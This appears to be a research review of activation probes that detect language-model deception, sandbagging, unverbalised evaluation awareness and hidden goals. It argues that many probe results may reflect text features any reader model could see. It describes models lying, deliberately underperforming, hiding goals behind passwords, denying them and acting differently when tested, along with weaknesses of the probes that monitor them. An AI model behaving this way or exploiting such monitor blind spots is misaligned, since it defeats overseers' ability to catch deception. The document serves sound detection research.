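Apollo published the responses it had used to test its probe, all written by Llama 3.3 70B. In 2026, an independent study ran them through five smaller models: Llamas with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion. The study averaged each small model's activations over the response, at one layer about a quarter of the way through the network, and trained a new linear probe on Apollo's labels. It was designed to find out whether probes trained on one kind of deception work on another, but these are reader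 probes because none of the five models had told the lies.

On the sandbagging data, which contain 512 honest and 420 deceptive dialogues, all five reader probes had AUROCs between 0.99 and 1.00, including the probe on a model with one seventieth of the lying model's parameters. A high score on these data is therefore no evidence that a probe on Llama 70B reads Llama's beliefs. The responses answer multiple-choice questions, so the readers may have relied on format or style.

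The readers had an easier task than Apollo's probe, so their similar scores don't show that they are equally good at detecting lies. They had trained on other sandbagging responses from the same dataset, while Apollo's probe had to generalize from much simpler examples. The small models' probes failed when they had to generalize in a similar way. Those trained on role-playing lies had AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging, so they systematically ranked honest responses as more deceptive. Across all 30 combinations of model, training set and different test set, the average AUROC was 0.468.

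This contrast could reflect a real self-advantage. Llama 70B may have an internal state for deception that stays the same across situations, while smaller readers can only learn each situation's surface features. But Llama 70B is also much larger than the readers, and the training examples were different. To separate these explanations, researchers could train a probe on Apollo's instruction pairs using the activations of another model with about 70 billion parameters, then test it on the responses Llama wrote.

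The role-playing data help interpret a result by Cooney and colleagues. They trained lie detectors separately on 31 open-weight models, from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, that had given false answers to trivia questions because of instructions, pressure or role-play. The detectors worked better on more capable models, which the team took as some evidence that models' representations of their own honesty become easier to read as the models improve. But every probe was on the model that had told the lies, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a more capable liar from the effect of a more capable reader.

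The test on Apollo's data gave different reader models the same text. On the role-playing lies, the AUROC rose from 0.863 for the 1-billion-parameter Llama to 0.908 for the 3-billion and 0.936 for the 8-billion. These figures are rough because the data include only 84 honest dialogues, but they suggest that detection can improve with model size even when the model is reading another model's lies, and the trend across the 31 models may partly reflect better reading.

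Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, studied probes on Gemma 3 models from 1 to 27 billion parameters and found that high scores on clean data collapsed when the type of text changed. If all the Gemma models read the same transcripts from another source, the high scores show again that outside readers can detect such lies. But the scores aren't evidence about outside readers if each model read its own lies.

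#### Probes on the model before further training

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, used probes to decide which of a model's responses humans should check carefully during training. Their main dataset, DolusChat, has 65,000 examples. Each includes a system prompt containing an embarrassing fact, such as a shipment that fell short, a user's question about it, and two prepared responses, one truthful and one deceptive. People or commercial models wrote these responses, so here too the probed model only read them.

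A linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B separated truthful from deceptive responses in DolusChat with an AUROC of 0.996. Probes on Llama and Qwen models of matching sizes did almost equally well, and probes on larger models did only slightly better. Each lie in DolusChat contradicts a fact in the prompt, so a model can recognise it without knowing anything that other models don't, and probes on different models should perform about equally well.

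The same study comes closest to a matched reader control for lies. After further training, the model wrote new responses, some of them deceptive. The team had the original model read these responses and applied the probe to its activations. As a check, they trained another probe on the further-trained model's own activations. For both Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, the two probes gave the same rate of undetected deception, within error, at every setting of the detector and over three training runs.

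A probe on the model that told the lies therefore had no visible advantage over one on its predecessor. This is less surprising given that the lying model was a further-trained version of its predecessor and the prompt contained the facts needed to recognise the lies. The team also compared rates of missed lies on 200 test prompts, which could hide a small difference in AUROC.

Hollinsworth and colleagues found a more revealing pattern when they sorted lies by origin. Most of the deceptive responses that they collected from the models themselves came after an added instruction to deceive. A minority were spontaneous: 271 of 2,979 for the smaller model and 122 of 2,928 for the larger. To compare like with like, the team measured how often a deceptive response scored higher than a truthful response to the same prompt. For instructed lies this happened 90% to 100% of the time. For spontaneous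 lies the figures were much lower:

| Probe trained on | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| **The model's own responses** | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| **Responses by people or other models** | 0.54 | 0.53 |

At the cut-off used in practice, the detector flagged only 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's. If the probes detected a state of knowingly lying, that state should also occur when the model lies without being instructed to. But the spontaneous lies were subtle. Some relied on omission or euphemism, and some disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful version did. The labels are also uncertain in such cases, since the team's automatic judge agreed with a human on 86% of a sample of 50 DolusChat responses.

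Training on the model's own responses helped the probe detect spontaneous lies, especially for the larger model. This could mean that the probe learned a signal private to the model, or that it learned the model's writing style. Training the same kind of probe on another model's activations for the same responses would help distinguish these explanations.

The role-playing lies that von Klinski and colleagues collected would also suit a reader control. However, the team kept a question only if Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B all answered it correctly as ordinary assistants and all gave the false answer in character. The three models therefore share the relevant beliefs on every question. With no subset on which they disagree, the self-probe and reader probe would almost certainly tie.

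### Recovering an answer that the model withholds

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by looking for the withheld answer instead of a general sign of lying. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts the Concealed Information Test, a method from criminal investigation. In that test, an investigator shows a suspect several possible details of a crime, only one of which is real, and looks for a stronger reaction to the real one. Dingeto does this with multiple-choice questions.

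For each option, the method takes the model's activations at the option's last token. It then uses questions that the model answers honestly and correctly to find a "recognition direction", *w*:

$$w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q}\left(x_{q,\text{correct}} - \bar{x}_{q,\text{wrong}}\right)$$

*n* is the number of questions, *x* with the subscript "correct" is the list of activations for the correct option to question *q*, and the barred term is the average over the wrong options. On a new question, the method scores each option by how far its activations lie along *w* and takes the highest-scoring option as the answer the model recognises. On some of the new questions, the model has been instructed to give a wrong answer and does so, although it knows the right one.

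Across eight models from five families, the method recovered the withheld answer with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, against 0.25 for guessing. On questions that the models did not know, it scored 0.28 to 0.40. The direction also affects behaviour. When Dingeto added it to the activations of a wrong option, Gemma 2 9B chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use requires this kind of evidence.

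This design answers the objection that the probe only detects an instruction to lie, because *w* comes entirely from honest trials. In a model trained to conceal answers, the method identified the withheld answer 82% of the time, compared with 30% for a predictor that used only the text. But Dingeto did not try the activations of a second model, and there is good reason to think they would often work too. The correct answer to an exam question is the same for every model, so the activations of a second model that can answer the question should also reveal the answer, whether or not the target says something false.

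The low scores on unknown questions do not rule this out. Models tend to lack the same facts, as the identical "I don't know" replies showed, so a reader would probably also do worse on questions the target could not answer. The informative questions are those the target can answer and the reader cannot. If the target's activations still reveal the right answer there, it cannot have come from the reader.

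One of Dingeto's comparisons does show that it matters whose activations the method uses. RMU, an unlearning procedure intended to remove dangerous knowledge, reduced the recovery of correct answers in Gemma 2 9B from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for questions whose answers the model had never known. Researchers need the target's own activations to tell whether it is hiding knowledge or has lost it, because an outside reader would identify the same answers to the unchanged questions before and after the procedure.

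It is harder to judge how much knowledge the model has lost. RMU disrupts the activations for the unwanted subject, and the method reads those same activations. The low score shows that the usual signal is gone, but the knowledge might survive in a form the probe cannot detect. Dingeto acknowledges that other researchers have restored some unlearned knowledge with light fine-tuning.

#### When truth and the expected answer coincide

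In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) explains why a low score from such a probe is hard to interpret. In his experiments, a system prompt gives the model a secret value, either 0 or 1. The model should report the true value to an ally and the opposite value to a rival. On ally trials, the true value and the value the model should report are always the same, so a probe trained only on these trials cannot show which of the two it has learned. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

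On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so the same scores have two AUROCs that must add up to one:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{expected answer}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

A probe that has learned the expected answer will look like a truth probe that has failed badly. This happened with a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned through rewards to deceive every rival. A probe trained on ally trials scored 0.006 for truth on rival trials. When Jayabahu trained on both kinds of trial, so that the two labels differed, the score was 1.000. The experiment shows that the true value was still easy to recover, but it does not isolate the cause of the improvement, because the second probe also had about twice as many examples, including labelled lies.

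Dingeto's method has the same ambiguity, since on honest trials the correct option is also the one the model is about to choose. Dingeto's tests on false answers largely resolve it for those cases, because the method picked out the correct option and not the one the model gave, which a probe for the expected answer would not do. By contrast, a two-option probe that had scored 0.985 by tracking the model's output fell to chance when Dingeto trained it on honest trials and tested it on false answers.

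A probe's success on concealed answers is therefore informative, but its failure has at least two possible explanations. The model may lack the knowledge, or the direction the probe learned on honest trials may no longer track that knowledge. This ambiguity matters most for the unlearning result, where Dingeto treats a low score as evidence that the knowledge is gone.

Jayabahu points out that the probe may be reading a retained copy of the system prompt, which states the secret value. Its perfect score therefore does not show a belief either. Probes trained on both kinds of trial reached 1.000 on versions of Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral, including some that did not reliably deceive rivals. The value is public, so an outside reader should easily recover it.

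Jayabahu also applies the argument to probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions, like Apollo's. Their labels record which instruction the model received, not whether it lied. If the two instructions are equally common, then on questions where the deceptive instruction calls for a lie, these labels agree at the rate

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-d_{\text{honest}})+d_{\text{deceptive}}\right]$$

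where each *d* is the share of responses that are lies under that instruction. A model that never lies when told to be honest and lies 80% of the time when told to deceive gives an agreement of 90%. At 100%, the training data cannot distinguish a lie detector from an instruction detector.

The useful cases are therefore those in which the model is told to deceive but tells the truth anyway. In the two tests with enough such cases, probes trained on other wordings of the instructions separated actual lies from refusals to lie with AUROCs of 0.607 and 0.080. But in another test, the probes could still tell the two instructions apart when Jayabahu inserted responses that did not mention the secret value and so could not be lies about it. A reader probe could learn the difference between the instructions from the same prompts.

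## Probes for awareness of being evaluated

Developers test language models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, but the results mean little if a model recognises the test and behaves differently. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that a request looks like a test, but they may also recognise one without writing this, and probes are meant to detect those cases. However, most researchers have scored their probes against labels that record where a prompt came from, not whether the model recognised it as a test.

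### Labels that come from the prompt

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, introduced a method that later studies reused. They gave Llama 3.3 70B questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". The probe is the average difference between the activations at the "yes" and "no" answers. To score a new prompt, they measured how far each token's activations lay along this direction and averaged over the tokens.

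Nguyen and colleagues tested the probe on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half typical of tests and half typical of ordinary use. It separated the two halves with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length, 0.598 for the number of special characters, and 0.517 for random directions. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because they used the same prompts to choose the best of the model's 80 layers and tried the random directions only at that layer. The baselines also use almost none of the information in a prompt's wording.

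Whether a prompt is labeled "test" doesn't depend on which model reads it, so there is no subset of prompts where the models' labels differ. Anyone who trains evaluation-awareness probes on many models has therefore, in effect, used each model as a control for the others.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, did this with 35 open-weight models, using the same recipe and part of the same dataset. These are some of their AUROCs:

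| Model | Best layer | Average over layers |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.2 1B Instruct** | 0.860 | 0.556 |
| **Gemma 3 12B Instruct** | 0.810 | 0.506 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B Instruct** | 0.718 | 0.552 |
| **Qwen3 14B, reasoning on** | 0.696 | 0.495 |

The highest score, 0.860, came from a model with 1 billion parameters. With that model as the reader, the self-advantage of Llama 3.3 70B is 0.816 − 0.860 = −0.044, although the two studies didn't use exactly the same prompts. The 70B model's score is therefore not evidence of a state specific to it.

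The probe's success in so many models could mean that they are all aware of being tested, or that they all encode features of the text that differ between the two halves of the dataset, such as formality or subject. Nayan and colleagues favour the first explanation. When they asked the models directly whether chat transcripts came from evaluations, those with up to 2 billion parameters did little better than chance, and accuracy across models was unrelated to the probe's score. They conclude that models encode more about evaluation than their answers express. But a probe that had picked up formality would produce the same pattern, since a model can encode formality without connecting it to tests.

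The text alone reveals a good deal about where a prompt came from. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models finished transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. The models saw only the text, not activations, and their AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In a separate experiment, six models judged transcripts of real use that the same six had helped to write. All six rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the least test-like. On average, the judges classified 49.8% of transcripts from their own model family as evaluations, and 52.1% of those from other families. Different models seem to respond to much the same features of a text, including the style of the model that wrote it.

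### Does the signal grow with model size?

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the recipe to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They found that the probe's score rose with model size along a power law, and they proposed using this law to forecast the awareness of future models. Even if the law held, it would not show that larger models are more aware of their own situation, because larger models are also better readers in general. The same ambiguity affects the finding by Cooney and colleagues that lie detectors work better on more capable models.

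There are also reasons to doubt the law. Chaudhary and colleagues measured how far each AUROC was from 0.5, so a probe that scored 0.3 counted as much as one that scored 0.7. But a score of 0.3 means that the probe tended to rank ordinary prompts as more test-like than actual tests, which is hard to describe as awareness. Larger models also usually have more layers, which gives them more chances of an extreme score at their best layer. Finally, the team excluded the Qwen models from the main analysis. Qwen scores did not rise with size, which the team linked to reports that the models had seen benchmark questions in training.

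A 2026 study of 11 models from the Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 families found that probe scores did not follow a single law as model size increased. Within a family, the score did not rise smoothly with size and sometimes fell. In Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the best layer for the probe was late in small models and early in large ones. Nayan and colleagues' results don't fit a simple law either, since their 1-billion-parameter Llama scored higher than their 8-billion-parameter one.

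In one check, Chaudhary and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, with three chat templates, the fixed text that surrounds each turn of a conversation. The default template gave a much higher score than the other two. The model and prompts were the same, so the difference must have come from the formatting.

### Benchmark format and evaluation context

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested the influence of format directly. Most evaluation prompts look like exam questions and most deployment prompts look like casual requests, so a probe can separate them by layout alone. Devbunova added deployment prompts in benchmark format by having a language model rewrite real user requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. Devbunova also added evaluation prompts in casual format, using the opening lines of conversations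 from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogue.

The standard probe, on Llama 3.1 8B, learned only from ordinary benchmark questions and ordinary user requests. A second probe learned from all four kinds of prompt. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluations:

| Prompts | Correct label | Standard training | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Benchmark questions** | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
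| **Opening lines of test dialogues** | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| **User requests** | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **User requests in benchmark format** | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned to recognise benchmark format, rather than prompt length or formal tone. Devbunova had matched the lengths of the two kinds of training prompt, and when the requests were rewritten in academic language with the same layout, the probe still classified almost all of them as deployment.

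Devbunova's conclusion that the balanced probe learned the underlying context is doubtful, because the labels still follow the source of each prompt. The probe classified every opening line of an everyday conversation as an evaluation, even with the rest of the exercise removed, when the line gives a reader little reason to suspect a test. This suggests that the probe learned to distinguish dialogue in this dataset from requests by real users. Both probes also classified every prompt in AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests, as deployment, although researchers use these collections for safety tests. Another model's activations would probably support the same distinctions, but Devbunova used only one model.

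Nayan and colleagues gave 32 models the same four kinds of prompt and asked whether each prompt was an evaluation. The best AUROC was 0.622. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.508, down from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts. Probes on ten Gemma models did better, with best-layer scores between 0.63 and 0.75, so some signal remained after the change of format. But the average over layers was again close to 0.5 for most models, and all ten models still had the same labels.

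They report one more result in favour of a real representation. When they added text to prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B's answers fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%, but a probe trained on the original prompts still had an AUROC of at least 0.98. They conclude that the additions damaged the answers but not the representation. However, the additions were standard passages placed before or after each prompt, so the original wording and any cues in it were still there.

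### Matched pairs and steering

A probe can't learn layout from training examples that all have the same layout. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, August 2026) used 16 pairs of short sentences from earlier work by Hua and colleagues. The sentences in each pair differ only in what they state about the situation, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". The probe is the difference between the activations at the ends of the two sentences, averaged over the pairs.

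They built such a probe for each of six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. All six probes distinguished prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark, from prompts in WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. At each model's best layer, the probe's AUROC was above 0.7.

The matched pairs address part of Devbunova's objection, since the probe did not learn its direction from benchmark layouts. But the test prompts still differ in topic, style and length, as Heidari and colleagues acknowledge, and a direction for talk about assessment, or for artificial situations, might separate them. The pairs also don't make the label specific to a model, because any model can detect the word "evaluator". We would again expect probes to succeed on all six models if they only picked up information in the shared text.

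#### Does the probe predict what the model writes?

Heidari and colleagues also used a label that depends on the model. They sampled three answers from each model to each of 1,000 MASK prompts, and another language model rated from 0 to 3 how clearly each answer showed awareness of being tested. At least 93.9% of every model's answers received a 0. The rank correlation between these ratings and the probe's scores never exceeded 0.19, which they describe as weak.

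The correlation is partly low because suspicion is so rare. If a share *p* of answers voice suspicion, and all of these have the same rating, the rank correlation ρ is roughly related to the AUROC by

$$\rho = (2\,\text{AUROC}-1)\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

For Qwen3 32B, 5.3% of answers had a rating above 0, and the largest correlation was 0.188. If each answer counts separately, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.74, or 0.26 if the direction is reversed. For Nemotron 49B, only 0.17% of answers had a rating above 0, so even a perfect probe would have a correlation of 0.07.

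The comparison with random directions is stronger evidence against the probe. For Qwen3 32B, random directions reached a correlation of 0.134, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.67. They did better than the probe for four of the six models. The probe therefore shows little sign of predicting which prompts make a particular model suspicious.

#### What steering adds

Heidari and colleagues then pushed the activations of four models towards the "evaluation" end of the direction. The average rating rose by as much as 1.5 points in Qwen3 8B, 0.7 in Olmo3 7B and 0.2 in Olmo3 32B. Qwen3 32B responded erratically and sometimes returned nothing. The strongest pushes were as large as the model's typical activations, so some disruption is unsurprising.

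Nayan and colleagues compared their steering with equal-sized pushes in random directions. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B at three layers at once, its AUROC for telling evaluation transcripts from others fell from 0.676 to 0.552. A random push changed it by only 0.009. Steering also changed the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, raising it when they pushed towards "evaluation" and lowering it when they pushed towards "deployment".

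These results show that the model uses the direction when producing output, which meets Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use and answers the objection that the direction is only a by-product of reading the prompt. They do not show that the direction normally represents a conclusion that the model itself is being tested. If a direction represents tests in general, adding it to the activations should also make a model write about tests, even if it is active whenever the model reads about a school exam. Other models have such a direction too, and steering each of them along its own would have similar effects.

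An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues shows how unspecific the effects of steering can be. They told Llama 3.3 70B to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering along the probe's direction recovered less than 5% of the loss, while a sentence in the prompt suggesting real deployment recovered 83%. They also steered with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate patterns. The best relevant feature recovered 25%, and a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered 21.8%.

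### A model that marks the tests it recognises

A better label would record whether a particular model believed each prompt was a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, built a model to provide such labels. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a company whose "X100" models put the sign § in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to use the marker without discussing it or the possibility of a test in its reasoning.

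The marker responds strongly to what the model is told about its situation. These are the percentages of answers that contained it, when the system prompt identified the model as an X100 and, in two of the conditions, also stated whether it was being evaluated:

| Prompts | No statement | "Evaluated" | "Not evaluated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MMLU exam questions** | 99.7 | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| **HarmBench harmful requests** | 5.0 | 94.3 | 0.0 |
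| **WildChat conversations** | 14.8 | 62.1 | 0.2 |
| **AgentHarm tasks with tools** | 0.0 | 6.3 | 0.0 |

Unless told explicitly that it is being tested, the model mostly marks exam questions and misses safety tests. Its training encouraged this to some extent, because the developers rewarded it for using the marker on benchmark prompts and omitting it on WildChat prompts. So although the model sets the marker itself, the marker may partly track benchmark format, as Devbunova's standard probe did.

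Donnelly and colleagues then tested whether ten probes could predict the marker. They built the probes on the original Qwen3.5-27B and applied them to the trained model's activations, so no probe could learn what § meant. They scored the probes separately on four sets of prompts: WildChat, the reasoning benchmark BBH, and two sets with planted hints of evaluation, EvalAwareBench and Triggers.

Just before the model began its reasoning, the best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 over the four sets. It was trained on sentences in which the original model voiced suspicion. Four probes built from contrasting statements, including the 16 pairs that Heidari and colleagues used, had medians between 0.45 and 0.56.

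Even the 0.661 probably overstates the best probe's performance. On BBH, a prompt's first word predicts the marker with an AUROC of 0.973, so a high score there shows little. Without BBH, the best probe scores 0.794 on WildChat, 0.512 on EvalAwareBench and 0.527 on Triggers, for a median of 0.527. Donnelly and colleagues also tried 12 neutral directions unrelated to evaluation, choosing layers in the same way. The 95th percentile of these directions' scores had a median of 0.692, higher than the best probe's. The best versions of two methods that translate activations into words had similar medians, 0.717 and 0.632.

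In the same model, steering activations along the direction from the 16 pairs raised the marker rate on WildChat from 14.8% to 37.5%, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 0.9%. Yet as a probe on WildChat, this direction predicted the marker no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.477. The two tests differ somewhat, since the steering acted on six layers and the probe read only one. But successful steering does not validate a probe's readings, because a direction can influence a behaviour even when its activity without steering doesn't indicate when the behaviour will occur.

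None of the probes were trained on examples labelled with the marker, so the model's activations may contain information about it despite these low scores. A probe trained on such examples might do much better.

#### What the original model writes about the same prompts

Donnelly and colleagues compared the trained model's use of the marker with the behaviour of the original Qwen3.5-27B. They gave both models 3,176 prompts from 16 datasets and checked whether the original called each prompt a test question in its reasoning. The trained model used the marker 72.4% of the time when the original did so and 16.5% of the time when it did not.

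The original model wrote this on about a tenth of the prompts. Its remarks alone therefore predict the marker with an AUROC of about 0.65, close to the best probe's median. The similarity is only suggestive, because the probe was scored within single datasets and the remarks were scored across 16 datasets pooled together. Pooling makes prediction easier, since exam questions tend to get both remarks and markers while most other prompts get neither.

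The two models also agree on only one kind of suspicion. The trained model was less likely to use the marker (10.6% against 23.7%) when the original wrote that the user was trying to evaluate it, which happened mainly with safety prompts. A reader probe might do better than the original's written remarks, because activations can contain suspicions that the original never wrote down.

### Predicting whether a model will voice suspicion

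Ordinary models have no marker, but researchers can sample many answers to a prompt and record whether any of them voice suspicion. In 2026, Aranguri, of the interpretability company Goodfire, tried to predict this from a model's output probabilities. The method takes a fixed sentence, "The user might be testing", and calculates how likely the model is to write it next:

$$P(s \mid c) = \prod_{t} P(s_t \mid c, s_1,\ldots,s_{t-1})$$

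Here *c* is the prompt plus any reasoning so far, and *s* is the sentence, with tokens *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on. The monitor needs no training, and the model doesn't have to write the sentence.

Aranguri applied the monitor to Kimi K2.5, a large Chinese open-weight model, to predict which prompts from Fortress, a safety benchmark, would produce at least one suspicious answer in 100. Before the model had written any reasoning, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.77. With the sentence "This is clearly a test", it reached 0.83.

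The label here depends on the model, because a prompt that makes Kimi suspicious may not make Qwen suspicious. But suspicion seems to depend much more on the prompt than on the individual answer. Whether a prompt ever produced a suspicious answer explained 24.9% of the variation in the monitor's score, compared with only 0.4% for whether the particular answer was suspicious. If some prompts look more like tests than others, a different model's probabilities might predict Kimi's suspicions quite well.

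Aranguri also ran the monitor on Qwen3 32B, with similar results, but used each model's probabilities to predict only that model's behaviour. An easy first test would use the answers already collected to check whether Qwen's probabilities predict which prompts make Kimi suspicious, and vice versa.

### The missing comparison

Developers' reports compare models and training stages, but the comparisons that other researchers cite concern what the models write. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed voiced awareness of being evaluated rising from 20% to 80% during training. Donnelly and colleagues cite a test of two later models by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being evaluated without being asked in only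 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. These rates show that models react differently to tests, but not whether one model's activations contain information about its own reactions that another model's activations lack.

Heidari and colleagues compared activations across training stages of the open Olmo3 models. The probe already separated MASK from WildChat in the base models, before any training to follow instructions. Less than 1% of the base models' answers mentioned a suspicion of being evaluated, compared with 3% to 6% by the end of training. An earlier stage would be a good control for a later one, but the published comparison applied each stage's probe only to that stage's own activations.

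A full test would apply the procedure of Ashuach and colleagues to model A's marker, or to the share of its answers that express suspicion, with model B as the reader. Neither Donnelly and colleagues nor Aranguri reports such a test. Both models should process only the prompts, without A's reasoning, because any suspicion in that reasoning would reveal the label.

Researchers should compare the two probes within each dataset, because the marker appears on nearly every MMLU question and almost no AgentHarm task, so any model that recognised the dataset could predict the marker. They should also record B's own reactions and compare the probes separately on prompts that did and did not make B suspicious. They need enough prompts on which models differ. For example, Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 often treated tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, as real, while Claude Opus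 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro more often took explicit signs of evaluation as decisive.

The original Qwen3.5-27B is the best first reader for the marked model. Even if the marked model's probe beat the original's, the extra information might concern only the habit of printing §, which training taught only to the marked model. Using voiced suspicion in two ordinary models avoids that problem, although a self-advantage there could reflect a greater readiness to mention tests rather than a greater ability to recognise them.

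## Hidden goals and identical answers from different models

Researchers who study hidden goals can collect the same reply from two models, only one of which is lying, so that the text doesn't reveal whether the reply is a lie. Suppose one model secretly steers customers towards a cloud company and another does not. When a user asks whether they favour any company, both say no. A third model that reads only the question and the reply cannot tell which denial is false.

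*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, an article by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a model that could lie in this way. The model always uses the word "incidentally" when it answers physics questions, and it denies having this goal unless the questioner gives a password. Someone who sees only the interrogation would find no clue to the goal, but the physics answers contain one.

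In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth and colleagues call a falsehood contextual if the conversation alone exposes it, and introspective if not. A second model may still detect an introspective falsehood easily. One of their tests used 90 politically sensitive questions about China, on which Chinese models sometimes repeat the government's position. For all but the smallest model, their probes separated false answers from truthful ones with AUROCs of at least 0.98. But Claude Haiku 4.5 had labeled the answers after reading only the question and the final answer, so an outside reader could evidently tell them apart too. An outside reader has much less evidence when a model denies having a hidden goal.

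### Holding the answer fixed

If two models give word-for-word identical replies to the same questions, a reader model computes the same activations for both sets. Its scores for the lies then have exactly the same distribution as its scores for the honest denials. AUROC counts a tied pair as half, so

$$P(s_{\text{lie}} > s_{\text{honest}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{lie}} = s_{\text{honest}}) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

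A larger reader or more training examples cannot improve on this. A probe that does better must be using the activations of the two models that gave the replies.

Those activations may differ for reasons unrelated to lying. Fine-tuning changes a model's activations on almost any text, and here every lie comes from one model and every honest denial from the other. A probe trained on these labels could learn to identify the model instead of detecting lies, and it would then separate the two models just as well on unrelated text, such as a recipe.

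Crossing the goals guards against this. Researchers take a second model with a hidden goal of its own and ask both models about both goals:

| | Asked about cloud companies | Asked about invented citations |
|---|---|---|
| **Model that promotes a cloud company** | Lie | Honest denial |
| **Model that invents citations** | Honest denial | Lie |

A probe that recognised the model would give one row higher scores than the other, and a probe that responded to the topic would favour one column. The lies fall on the diagonal, so neither pattern matches them. If the effects of model, topic and lying simply add up, the effect of lying is

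$$\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(s_{AA}-s_{BA})-(s_{AB}-s_{BB})\right]$$

where, for example, $s_{AB}$ is the average score when model A denies having model B's goal. Any constant difference between the models or the topics cancels out. The calculation requires a single probe, or at least scores on a common scale.

Each model received special training on the topic of its own goal, so even in this test, higher scores on the diagonal could come from that training and have nothing to do with lying.

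### Eight models that deny their goals

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested eight model organisms. Each is Qwen3.6-27B with a small adapter, trained to have a hidden goal and to deny it. Cooney and colleagues had built seven of them. The eighth, bird-labs, promotes a fictional cloud company.

In the comparison closest to the identical-answer design, two model organisms both denied having a particular goal, which only one of them had. The team removed the reasoning the models had written before answering, because it would have revealed the goal. Their probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, flagging 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

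The two sets of transcripts had the same structure but not necessarily the same words. If the organisms phrased their denials differently, a reader might learn something from the phrasing. Researchers could rule this out by running the same denials through both organisms. This would take little extra work, because without the reasoning each model is only reprocessing its reply anyway.

The team trained the probes on FIBS, not on denials of hidden goals. FIBS is a collection of 163,016 transcripts, mostly from other models, each labeled by whether the final reply contradicts something established earlier in the conversation. The team ran these transcripts through each organism and trained separate probes on its activations, so no probe could learn to tell the organisms apart.

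An organism's activations might still happen to produce high scores on every reply. The team's usual scoring method removes part of this effect. After the denial, they add the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compute the probe's score for the answers "Yes" and "No" separately. Subtracting one score from the other cancels any shift that affects both answers equally.

In the results for single organisms, the probe can't tell lies from honest replies by recognising the model, because both come from the same organism. The lies are the organism's denials of its own goal, and the honest replies are its denials of the other organisms' goals. The table compares the probe with the organism's self-report, which measures how much more likely the organism is to answer "No" than "Yes" when asked if it was truthful. The last column gives the share of lies that the probe caught with a cut-off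 that flagged at most 2% of the honest denials.

| Hidden behaviour | Probe AUROC | Self-report AUROC | Lies the probe caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Promotes a cloud company** | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |
| **Deflects requests that would harm animals** | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| **Flatters Anthropic researchers** | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| **Invents citations on AI safety** | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| **Promotes itself over other AI models** | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
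| **Assumes the user is a man** | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
| **Assumes the user is a woman** | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| **Answers maths wrongly in English** | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |

Topic alone cannot explain these scores either. If the probe always gave high scores to questions about animal welfare, it would do better on the organism that lies about animal welfare but worse on the others, whose denials on that topic are honest. A probe that scored by topic alone would have an average AUROC of about 0.5 over the eight organisms, while this probe averages 0.87.

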